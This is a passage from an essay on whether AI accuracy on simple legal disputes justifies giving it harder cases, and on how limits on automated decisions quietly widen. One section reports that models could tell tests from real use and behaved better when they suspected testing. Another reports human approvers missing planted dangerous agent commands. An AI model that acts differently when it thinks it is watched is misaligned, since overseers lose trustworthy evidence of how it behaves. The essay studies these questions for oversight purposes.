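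The mix of cases can also change while the system stays in the same tier. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compares how language models handle cases under the new and old versions of a statute. All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law ones, and newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law. Suppose a court's system gets 80% of new-law cases right and 20% of old-law cases. If 5% of its cases fall under the old law, it is right 77% of the time. If the court then clears a backlog in which half the cases fall under the old law, the same system is right 50% of the time.

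### The rule of three

An institution that reviews n independent cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

This "rule of three" gives 1% for 300 cases and 0.03% for 10,000. It slightly overstates the limit for very small samples. For ten faultless awards, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

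The limit applies only to cases like the ones reviewed. If 10,000 faultless decisions included 100 hard cases, the limit for hard cases is 3%, a hundred times the limit for the whole caseload. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 faultless decisions on hard cases, or about 30,000 decisions in all if one case in 100 is hard. If the system has decided no hard cases, the formula sets no limit on its error rate for them.

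The cases also have to be independent. A marketplace that settles 3,000 disputes by the same tracking rule has mostly tested one rule 3,000 times, so it has learned less about parcels the rule does not fit than the formula implies.

### Evidence from a different pattern of use

Software engineers have long faced the same problem. They treat a program's failure rate as depending on both the program and its operational profile, which is the mix of inputs it receives. A fault does no harm until some input triggers it, so a faulty program can run for years without failing if it never receives such an input.

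The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in June 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so one number grew too large for the space the program allowed for it. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 followed a different one.

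Engineers can still use old evidence if they know the failure rate for each type of input, because they can recalculate the average for a new mix. A system that fails on 0.5% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones will fail on about 10% of cases in a tier where one in five is hard. Engineers cannot do this calculation for a type of case the system has never handled.

### Easy questions that chatbots got wrong

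Only experiments can show how much error rates on easy and hard cases differ. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

The models made more mistakes as questions got harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But almost no range of questions was easy enough for the models to answer without error. Models that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The later models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which people checking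 the answers often accepted.

These results count against assuming that a system that can handle complicated disputes must be safe on small, simple ones. They also mean that a few silly mistakes on easy cases do not prove that a system will fail on hard ones. But the study is now mainly of historical interest because it left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as the leading models now do.

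### A drop of 27 points, and hardly any drop

More recent tests show both large and small differences in results between easy and hard problems. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) gave models 1,000 planning problems in Bangla. In one, a student has to print her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00 and reach the exam centre before the gate closes. Easy problems involved at most ten constraints and relevant facts, and hard ones more than 20.

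GPT-6 Luna found the correct plan for 96.0% of the easy problems that had a solution, but only 69.0% of the hard ones, so its error rate rose nearly eightfold, from 4% to 31%. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, fell from 91.6% to 59.6% even when it reasoned before answering.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, got only 13 of the 1,000 problems wrong. Even if all 13 were hard problems, it got about 97% of the 400 hard problems right. Masud and colleagues ran both GPT models at a low reasoning setting, so Luna might have done better at a higher one.

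Results on easy problems can be misleading, as the comparison between Luna and Sol shows. The two can have differed by at most a few points on easy problems, a gap that an institution might reasonably ignore if Luna were cheaper. On hard problems they differed by more than 20 points.

Engineering problems produced smaller differences. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems since updated with newer models, tested 11 models on problems generated from 150 templates. All 11 did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points. The five strongest still scored 94–98% on the advanced problems. For most models, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

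Hard problems also produced different kinds of mistakes. Engineers read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and attributed most of them to calculation slips. Conceptual errors, such as choosing the wrong formula, were more common on harder problems than on easy ones. So an institution could fix every fault it found in small cases and still know little about the conceptual errors that would appear in harder ones.

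### Hard for whom?

When institutions call a case hard, they usually mean that it is hard for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six collections by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They compared this ranking with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the length of the question. Most of these measures had little or no connection with how hard the questions were for the models.

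In *AraLingBench*, Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in 35 mostly small models tested on Arabic. The median score was 58% on questions that people had labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. There were only 26 hard questions, so a single answer moves a model's score on them by almost four points, but the scores did not fall steadily as difficulty rose.

Zhou and colleagues found a closer match between human and machine difficulty partly because they chose a measure to suit each task, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. Nobody has an equally good measure for legal disputes, and a model's own difficulty ratings are not a safe substitute. The mismatch can also favour machines. A dispute with 2,000 pages of emails is hard for a tired official but may be fairly easy for software if one email settles it.

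Kordi and colleagues also trained small models on questions from one level of difficulty and tested them on the others. The models improved most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, and some ended up worse than before the training. This matters to an institution that trains a system on its own simple cases and then uses it on complicated ones, but less to one that uses a general model, whose training already covered problems of every difficulty.

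### More of the same skill, or a different one

A hard case may simply require more steps of a familiar kind. Suppose a system gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never catches its own mistakes. It will get 2.5% of five-step cases wrong and 18% of 40-step cases. An institution can predict this sort of decline, at least roughly, from the system's results on easy cases.

The real decline may be steeper. By the same arithmetic, a model that solves 96% of problems with ten constraints should solve about 90% of those with 25. GPT-6 Luna solved only 69% of the hard problems, so unless those had many more than 25 constraints, the constraints probably made one another harder to satisfy. In the engineering test, each extra intermediate result raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, averaged over the models. Ten extra results would raise an error rate of 2% to about 12%.

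Other hard cases call for a skill that easy ones never test:

| Hard case | What makes it hard | What a record on missing parcels adds |
|---|---|---|
| A builder's account with 60 invoices | More steps of a familiar kind | Useful evidence, if someone also tests long cases |
| A claim under the old version of a law | Noticing that a different rule applies | Little |
| Two relatives who disagree about whether a payment was a loan or a gift | Deciding whom to believe | Almost nothing |
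| A tenant who says she did not get "reasonable" notice | Choosing between defensible readings of a vague word | Almost nothing |

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier problems usually helped models with harder ones in the same form, but had almost no effect or made the models worse when the same procedure appeared in another form.

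Legal tests show a related difference between neat questions and open-ended ones. *LexRubric* (2026), which compared 18 models on mainly Chinese legal tasks, found that most strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation. Exam questions usually contain the relevant facts and little else, whereas a person asking for advice may leave out the most important fact because she doesn't know it matters.

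The form of the evidence also matters. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested AI systems on real criminal cases with publicly released recordings or footage. They built one system around an open model and gave it tools for establishing facts. Its average score fell by 24 points when they replaced the audio with a written description. The experiment did not isolate the ability to judge whether a witness is truthful, but it suggests that success with documents is weak evidence of success in cases that depend on what people said and how they said it.

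### GPT-4o, law students and federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had done the same in the earlier experiment, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

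A record of easy cases might not show this difference. When precedent and sympathy favour the same side, the model and the judge reach the same result, so they could agree in thousands of simple cases. They would start to disagree only when precedent and sympathy favoured different sides, as they do in many of the hard cases for which an institution would want to use the record as evidence.

The judges were not obviously right, and whether GPT-4o's behaviour counts as a strength depends on the case. If precedent settles the appeal, a defendant's likeable personality should not change the outcome, and GPT-4o applied the law more faithfully than the judges did. If the law leaves room for mercy, GPT-4o missed something it should have considered.

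In a lecture in April 2026, Posner discussed several further experiments, including one in which judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. This is a technical question that can be hard even when the rules are clear. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is good evidence that AI can handle cases that are hard because they require following complicated rules.

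Posner thinks such consistency may also be a weakness, since law students apply rules rigidly too and few people would want them as judges. He adds that models learn from the official reasons in published opinions, which may differ from the judge's real reasons. If he is right, a model could write a convincing judgment in a difficult case without having learned how experienced judges decide such cases.

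Later research found the same rigidity in models from other companies. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

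### Newer models on real criminal cases

All the models that Katz and Zamir tested are now old, and some evidence suggests that newer ones take more account of circumstances. Tu and colleagues collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them to compare models. For each case, lawyers wrote three judgments. One recorded what the court had decided, another applied the statute mechanically, and the third relied on grounds that the law did not support.

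GPT-5.6 identified the exact charge in 89% of cases and the exact sentence in 85%. Its outcome was closest to the court's in 120 of the 128 cases, to the mechanical judgment in seven, and to the unsupported judgment in one. Three open models erred in the opposite direction, more often landing near the unsupported judgment. The best of them matched the court in about two thirds of cases.

GPT-5.6's results are impressive, but eight misses are too few to show what kind of mistake it tends to make. The comparison covers only outcomes, so a model could reach the court's sentence for a bad reason. The models may also have learned about some of these cases in training, since the recordings were public. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the results, but a model might still recognise a well-known case. Because the court's decision counts as correct, a model that improved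 on a poor judgment would lose marks.

### Questions with two defensible answers

Some legal disputes are hard because good lawyers disagree about the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 such questions from real cases and asked each model every question several times in identical wording. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer about who should win, even though the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible.

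But people disagree as well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that different models disagreed much less on legal questions than people did, even when researchers varied the models' settings and instructions. Katz and Zamir also found that models varied much less than people. These findings are compatible with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, because a model can sometimes contradict itself and still be more consistent than a group of judges.

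Consistency is valuable when a question has a right answer, but when it has two defensible answers, a single model used everywhere may give the same one in 100,000 disputes. Human judges would probably split, and the losing parties' appeals might lead a higher court to settle the question. Posner said in his lecture that for close calls he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

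An experiment with the Thai bar exam shows how agreement on settled questions can hide a difference on contested ones. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) asked three trained examiners and 26 language models to mark the same 15 essays. Every marker received the same question, official marking rules and model answer for each essay.

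For ten of the essays, the rules settled how to mark them, and all 29 markers (three examiners and 26 models) gave similar scores. For the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. On those five, 22 models scored in or near the majority's range, three scored between the two ranges, and only one came near the minority examiner's range, without staying within it.

Nobody could have predicted from the ten settled essays that the models would nearly all take the same side on the other five. A panel of several models would not have helped much, because almost none of them would have chosen the minority reading. However, fifteen essays are a small sample, and siding with the majority is often sensible.

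Researchers also disagree about whether models are ready for this work at all. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, responding to scholars and judges who have asked chatbots what a word in a contract or statute means. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) is more open to the idea. It studies whether models share people's judgments of what is reasonable, which means applying a loose standard rather than a fixed rule, and it cites early research suggesting that chatbots do share some human concepts in legal decisions. The tenant's dispute over her notice period requires that kind of judgment, and a record of reading tracking scans correctly could not show that a system has it.

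### When behaviour changes with the stakes

All these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way whether the stakes are low or high. Researchers found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish tests from real use, and that some misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. A good record from an obvious trial could therefore make a system look better than it is.

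Low stakes could have a similar effect, since the file a model reads usually shows whether the dispute is over 40 dollars or somebody's home. The model might take more shortcuts in small cases, or it might reason at greater length in serious ones and do better on them. There is little public evidence of either effect in tools that decide disputes, so the possibility is worth checking but doesn't justify assuming that the record is misleading.

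The people involved will probably behave differently when more money is at stake, because they have more reason to forge a receipt or hide an important email. The error rate on a given type of case can therefore rise with the stakes, even if the software and the legal question stay the same.

### The case for transfer

One argument that reliability carries over is that the same general abilities, such as reading carefully, keeping track of facts and applying a rule, help with both easy and hard cases. A system that is better at easy cases should therefore usually be better at hard ones.

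The evidence largely supports the idea that how AI systems rank on easy cases predicts how they rank on hard ones. In the Arabic test, models that did well at one level of difficulty tended to do well at the others, with correlations above 0.65. Tu and colleagues compared 14 AI systems and found that those that most often identified the right charge also came closest to the court's outcome. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order.

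A high correlation between accuracy on easy cases and accuracy on hard ones helps an institution choose between systems, but it does not give the error rate on hard cases. Suppose five systems get 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% of easy cases right, and 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of hard ones. The correlation is perfect, but the best system gets 40% of hard cases wrong.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a more precise way to judge whether success on some tasks carries over to others. The researchers rated the demands of 63 tasks, such as the knowledge or reasoning required, and used the results to profile the abilities of 15 models. They could then predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly by comparing its profile with the question's demands. This worked better than other prediction methods, especially on tasks and tests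 that were new to the predictor.

An institution could in principle use this approach to estimate how its system would handle a new kind of dispute. But the profiles came from tasks with a wide range of demands. An institution can't build such a profile from a record of only simple parcel disputes, just as a high jump with the bar at one metre can't show which athletes could clear two.

The evidence that reliability carries over from easy cases to hard ones is best for problems that have one right answer and differ mainly in length or in the complexity of the rules. The strongest models now lose little or no accuracy on the harder versions of some of these problems, so an institution that refused to consider them for anything beyond small claims would be ignoring good evidence. But that evidence comes from tests that included hard problems, not from success on easy ones. There is much less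 evidence for disputes about credibility or vague standards, and in the Thai exam even perfect agreement on the settled essays did not predict how one-sided the models would be on the contested ones.

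## How limits on automated decisions widen

Institutions can hand hard cases to a system without any evidence that it can decide them. They may raise the maximum claim value because the courts are full, or keep a pilot running because nobody has time to replace it. The system's use then extends beyond what the evidence supports, even if it still decides its original cases as well as ever.

### Five routes

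| Route | Example | Usual pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A higher money limit | A tribunal for claims up to $5,000 starts taking claims up to $20,000 | Inflation, and queues in the higher courts |
| New subjects | Software for missing parcels starts deciding disputes over rent deposits | Another department needs to cut costs |
| Consent becomes a default | Parties who once had to opt in now have to opt out | Convenience, and too few volunteers |
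| A pilot that never ends | Temporary rules stay in force for years | Nobody has time to write permanent ones |
| A thinner human check | An official who used to read every draft now reads one in ten | More cases, and long runs of drafts without a mistake |

Raising a limit or adding a subject is usually a visible decision, because somebody has to change a number or a list in a law or contract. Changes to consent, pilots and human checks can be much harder to notice. One edit to a web form can turn an option into a default, and managers can extend a pilot by moving its end date.

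Human review can become less thorough without anyone deciding that it should. If an official receives twice as many draft decisions, she has half as long for each, even though the rule that an official must approve every decision has not changed.

An extension is deliberate if someone with the authority to widen a system's use does so openly and in advance. In mission creep, the wider use comes first, and the justification comes later or never. A deliberate extension can still be a mistake, since a legislature may openly assign a system cases that the system decides badly. But people who disagree can at least object before the first case, and they know whom to hold responsible. An institution can also announce an extension before it has evidence to support it, as the American Arbitration Association did when it described its AI Arbitrator as "designed to mature into additional domains".

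### Claims that take seconds to write

Backlogs push institutions to widen the limits in several of these ways at once. A court short of judges can raise a limit, add a subject or give each draft less attention.

Briggs expects a "tsunami" of AI-drafted claims, which would make the backlogs worse. He doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges, and he rules out higher court fees, citing a 2017 Supreme Court case in which the trade union Unison successfully challenged the fees for employment tribunals. He argues that courts will therefore have to automate much of their response to these claims or be overwhelmed.

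This is a good argument about capacity, but it is no reason to think the software will decide well. A court with 50,000 extra claims needs 50,000 extra decisions whether its pilot succeeded or failed. Delay harms people too, so a court may reasonably accept some risk of error to avoid it, but a large backlog is not evidence that the risk is small.

Brazilian judges already work under this kind of pressure. Briggs cites a study that found they issue an average of nine decisions per working day, or about one every 53 minutes in an eight-hour day. Brazil requires judges to train before they use AI in their work. Judges who use a private subscription model are personally responsible for the decision and everything in it, but they face no equivalent liability when they use a tool that the courts have approved. This difference may steer judges towards tools that the courts can monitor, but it also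 removes one reason to check what those tools produce.

### The wrong procedure for tens of thousands of passengers

England and Wales have their own simplified procedure for small cases, in which people make the decisions. The Single Justice Procedure, introduced in 2015, lets one magistrate decide cases on paper for minor charges such as driving without insurance or watching television without a licence, according to Heart's *Hundreds of train fare evasion cases quashed after unlawful prosecutions* (2025). A trial in a magistrates' court normally needs at least two magistrates.

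The procedure is available only for offences that cannot lead to prison. The defendant must be an adult or a company and must have received the papers. Anyone who pleads not guilty or asks for a hearing goes to an ordinary court, but the case can go ahead on paper if the defendant never replies. The law also provides for an "automatic online conviction option" that a defendant can accept instead.

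Train companies may use the procedure only for the "railway offences" listed in a 2016 order, most of which are breaches of railway byelaws. The list excludes offences under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, under which a passenger who fails to produce a ticket can be fined up to £500. Four companies used the procedure for these offences anyway, over several years. Goldspring (2024), in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie*, put the number of cases at more than 74,000, and the Ministry of Justice's *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025) later put it at about 60,000. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because it was published after the courts had voided what Heart described as the last 500 cases.

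Northern alone brought 28,631 of these prosecutions between August 2020 and May 2024, according to The Railway Magazine's *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped*. That is about 21 a day. Each charge had to name an offence, so anyone who compared it with the 2016 list could have spotted the mistake, and a few lines of software could have rejected every one. A machine can enforce a limit better than busy people do when the limit is a fixed list.

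The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that there was no coordinated oversight of private prosecutors, its term for companies and public bodies that bring criminal cases but are not among the main criminal justice agencies. City, University of London's *Northern Trains Ltd v Ballington* describes a general concern that the law on fares causes confusion and that the people who enforce it lack clear policies. Passengers were unlikely to notice the error, because someone who knows she had no ticket has little reason to look up which procedure the company may use. The error reached the courts after the Department for Transport told the Ministry of Justice about it.

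Goldspring, the Chief Magistrate and senior district judge for England and Wales, treated the cases as though they had never happened, because a single magistrate had no power to try them. He could have set aside each conviction individually, but that would have meant notifying the parties and listing every case again at its original court. He noted that some of the passengers would undoubtedly have been found guilty in the ordinary way. The companies accepted that people should get their fines and costs back.

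### A limit that the defendant has to raise

Another limit on fare prosecutions turned out to be much weaker. A review by state-owned train companies raised doubts about prosecuting passengers who had already appealed against a penalty fare for the same journey and lost. The regulations seemed to forbid this unless the company had cancelled the penalty fare in time. In the 2024 case, both train companies had broadly agreed that such prosecutions were invalid.

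In February 2025 Goldspring ruled in *South Eastern Trains Limited -v- Nana Monteiro and also -v- Lejhae Levy* that they were lawful. He reasoned that otherwise a passenger who lost a hopeless appeal would be safe from prosecution, while one who never appealed would not. The regulations therefore bar prosecution only while an appeal is in progress. If a company breaks that rule, the defendant must raise and prove the breach, and the court has no duty to look into it.

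His reading of the regulations is sensible, but a limit offers little protection if the defendant has to raise it and the procedure can convict people who never reply. The 2016 list was stronger because it determined whether the magistrate had any power to decide the case, so it applied even to passengers who had never heard of it.

### Quick to spread, slow to repair

The human check in the Single Justice Procedure is also weak before a case reaches the magistrate. The Magistrates' Association's *Response to Consultation on the Oversight and Regulation of Private Prosecutors* (2025) supports the procedure because it reduces backlogs and delay. But the association wants prosecutors to be required to read what defendants say in mitigation, such as an illness or a bereavement, before the magistrate receives the case. A prosecutor who had read it could drop a case that was no longer in the public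 interest. The association also wants published figures on how many defendants never enter a plea.

The Ministry of Justice's consultation proposed similar safeguards, along with a compulsory code and inspections. It followed a campaign by Tristan Kirk, a reporter at the London Evening Standard, to open the Single Justice Procedure to scrutiny, according to the Law Gazette. Private prosecutors prosecuted 325,256 defendants in the magistrates' courts in 2023, 26% of the total, including cases outside that procedure. The consultation closed in May 2025. Thirteen months later the government was still considering the responses, according to *Private Prosecutions*, a parliamentary answer by the justice minister, Sackman (2026).

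The original decision to let train companies use the procedure was deliberate, and the 2016 order set out its limits in writing. Using it for the 1889 Act was creep, because nobody had authorised it. If the government had added that Act to the list, the same passengers might have received the same fines lawfully, but the extension would have been deliberate, and Parliament or the press could have asked whether one magistrate reading papers was enough for such cases.

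### From condominiums to car crashes

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal expanded much more openly. According to Mondaq's *Major Roadblock in BC's Minor Injury Reforms*, the province created it in 2012 to decide condominium disputes and added small claims of up to C$5,000 in 2017. In 2019 it gained power to decide road injury claims of up to C$50,000. Since 2024 it has also heard claims about intimate images shared without consent.

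These subjects need different skills. A dispute over condominium parking may depend on the building's bylaws, while a whiplash claim depends on medical evidence and a guess about how long the pain will last. Someone whose intimate images are online needs an order within days, before the images spread. People decide all of these cases, and an adjudicator can learn a new subject or hand the case to a colleague who knows it. If a machine's authority expanded in the same way, the province could infer very little from its record on parking about how well it would judge injury claims.

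The pressure to add road injuries came from the province's public car insurer. Burns (2022) reports in *Law sending minor injury claims to tribunal ‘comprehensive effort at reform’* that improving the insurer's finances was a key priority for the government, and that the attorney general, David Eby, had called the insurer a "dumpster fire". The government would have had the same reason to want cheaper decisions if the tribunal's record had been poor.

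Eby nevertheless made the change in public, through the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Amendment Act, 2018* (2018), which added "accident claims" to the tribunal's governing law. Shannon Salter, the tribunal's first chair, had expected its small claims limit to rise gradually. Instead, the tenfold jump in the sums it could award came with a new type of claim.

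According to Law360 Canada's *Constitutional Validity of Legislation*, only the tribunal can decide whether an injury counts as "minor". If the injury is minor, the law presumes that the damages fall below C$50,000. The province's Supreme Court must then dismiss or pause a claim that belongs to the tribunal, unless that would be unjust or unfair. The tribunal's decisions therefore help determine how many cases it gets. An institution that sorted cases for its own software would be in the same position and would have a reason to call more of them easy.

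### The constitutional challenge

The Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia, whose members had an interest in keeping injury claims in court, challenged the scheme under section 96 of the Constitution Act, 1867. Canadian judges interpret that section as protecting the core powers of the provinces' highest trial courts. Chief Justice Hinkson agreed in 2021 and ruled the road injury powers unconstitutional, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Section 96 and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2021). Its author had been an expert witness for the tribunal.

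A divided Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in May 2022. One of Chief Justice Bauman's reasons was that different levels of Canadian court had historically shared personal injury cases, according to Castanet Kamloops' *Moving some ICBC matters to tribunal acceptable top court rules*. Judges also kept a substantial role under the scheme because they could review the tribunal's findings on fault and damages on roughly the same standard as an appeal (BC Injury Law, *BC Court Of Appeal Splits on Civil Resolution Tribunal Constitutionality*). The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case that December (Schmitz, 2022, *SCC rejects trial lawyers’ bid to appeal failed Charter challenge*).

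The challenge settled whether the province had the power to move these claims, but not whether the tribunal would decide them correctly. Still, because the law publicly specified the subject, the limit and the exceptions, opponents knew what to challenge, and the courts examined the whole scheme. No passenger could have challenged the train companies' practice in this way, because no one had published a decision announcing it.

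### A temporary rule for almost ten years

England's electronic filing rules spread without a comparable debate. In 2015 the courts in London's Rolls Building, which hear business disputes, introduced CE-File, a system for starting claims and submitting documents online at any hour. The system needed procedural rules, so the courts issued a "pilot" practice direction called PD 51O. According to Briggs, Sir Colin Birss has since said the direction was "drafted in a hurry".

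As CE-File spread to other courts, so did the pilot rules. Nobody corrected their drafting errors until 2025, when the courts retired the rules after almost ten years. Pilot rules are attractive because they can override the ordinary rules of civil procedure, and judges can change them without putting a new instrument before Parliament. They are meant to allow quick corrections while the software is still changing. The courts used this flexibility to extend the CE-File rules, but hardly at all to improve them.

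Permanent rules were slow to arrive. In 2016 Briggs had recommended an online rules committee to work out the principles before the technology came in. Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 2022, and the committee, which started work in 2023, had still not issued any final rules by May 2026. Meanwhile the courts launched further pilots, for online money claims in 2017 and damages claims in 2021.

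Briggs objects that the officials and judges who wrote the pilot rules had no agreed principles to follow, so they shaped the rules around each new piece of technology as it arrived. He does not blame them or think they worked too slowly. Working groups did discuss the aims of the reforms, but in private.

The harm was probably modest, because CE-File handles documents and does not decide who wins. A pilot in which software decided small claims could last just as long for the same reasons. Each new court could adopt it because other courts already used it, and after ten years people might mistake its long use for a successful trial, even if nobody had compared its decisions with a judge's.

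### When people begin to trust the machine

Limits also weaken when people stop wanting them. A buyer who has won three quick refunds may see no need to involve a person in her next dispute, and an official who has read 500 sound drafts may skim the next one. This could be reasonable if the next case is similar, but not if they are trusting the system with a different kind of case before there is evidence that it handles such cases well.

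An experiment would be the best way to find out whether this happens. Researchers could show one group of officials a system that gets 20 easy cases right, and show another group the same system making four obvious mistakes. Both groups would then receive identical hard cases with some wrong advice. If the officials who had seen no mistakes accepted more of the wrong advice, their experience with the easy cases would have caused the difference.

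Surveys provide weaker evidence. The American Arbitration Association's September 2026 survey compared regular AI users with other arbitration professionals, so it cannot show that anyone's trust grew with experience. A second survey of the same people a year later would be more informative, especially if some had started using AI because their firm required it.

People's trust also depends on how an institution presents its decisions. Research from University College Dublin found that explaining how the AI reaches decisions made people trust AI-assisted court rulings more and less inclined to appeal when they lost (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). Explanations could spare people hopeless appeals, but if they also discourage justified ones, they will hide mistakes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give participants both correct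 and incorrect rulings and see which ones they still wanted to appeal.

### What programmers do after 750 sessions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, at first asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

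Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic suggests that these users now supervise it by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but someone who has switched off the approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so she could interrupt it more often even if she were paying less attention overall.

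These are correlations, and people who reach 750 sessions are unusual in having kept going. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, and 200 always approve everything automatically while 800 never do. If 160 of the automatic approvers and 240 of the others reach 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic suggests another explanation that doesn't depend on growing trust. Some users may simply have got round to changing a default setting that never suited them.

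Some of the extra freedom was probably justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Across all users, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was gradual, with no jump when new models came out. That suggests better models were not the only cause, and that users may have been learning to rely on abilities the agent already had.

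Anthropic also looked at products that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Some companies may also review the finished work in ways that Anthropic cannot see. The gap may therefore not mean that success on easy tasks made people careless with hard ones. Whatever the cause, a court should not assume that people will naturally check harder cases more closely.

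### From option to default

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams. In this "auto mode", software checks each action, lets safe ones go ahead and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, which suggests that many were approving them without reading. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

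Anthropic also tested human reviewers by hiring professional testers and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check caught most of them, however long the session had lasted.

This is better evidence than the usage figures, because Anthropic planted the commands and knew that each one should be refused. The decline over a session may still have causes other than fatigue, unless the company randomized when each command appeared. The data also come from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents can work for hours without stopping. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, since most of the testers missed even obvious dangers.

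The new default was a deliberate extension. Anthropic announced it a week ahead, published test results and lets users switch back. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A court that made machine decisions the default could copy all of this, but an official who trusted a draft too much would damage somebody else's case and might never hear of the mistake. Programmers mostly avoid this problem because when they trust an agent too much, they often damage their own projects and find out about it.

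### Limits that held

Some limits have survived strong pressure. The list of railway offences held even though enforcing it meant cancelling tens of thousands of cases. The law gave a single magistrate no power outside the list, so Goldspring did not have to weigh the benefits of fast justice against the breach. The limit's only failure was that nobody enforced it for several years.

Other limits held because an institution expected someone to challenge it. Canada kept visa refusals with officers while its sorting software spread to new programmes, and a refused applicant can ask a court to review the officer's reasons. In Estonia, the fast procedure for payday loans stopped because the Supreme Court required judges to examine whether lenders had broken the law, and the procedure gave judges no way to do so. In Quebec, a ruling that Law360 called "apparently novel" annulled an award for overreliance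 on AI after the losing company, which had enough at stake to do so, checked the arbitrator's sources.

In each of these cases a court could refuse to accept what the institution had done, and the breach was visible, such as an offence missing from a list or a citation to a nonexistent case. It is much harder to see when people start checking AI's work less carefully. Brazil's courts automatically register every use of AI by a judge, so an auditor could find the rulings that AI helped to write, but would still not know how long the judge had spent on the draft.

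## What evidence would justify moving to harder cases

An institution can stop its limit on AI decisions from drifting by writing down in advance what evidence would justify changing it. People who disagree about machine decisions could still agree on such a rule, because many of their disagreements are about measurable facts.

| Disagreement | Test | Result that should block promotion |
|---|---|---|
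| Whether reliability carries over to harder cases | The system decides the harder cases on paper | Its error rate exceeds a limit set beforehand |
| Whether judges would do better | Several judges decide the same cases without seeing its answers | It departs from a united panel more often than a single judge does |
| Whether small cases hide errors | Reviewers re-decide a random sample from the current tier | They find many errors that nobody appealed |
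| Whether some people suffer more of the errors | Separate results for each case type and group | One group does clearly worse than it would with human deciders |
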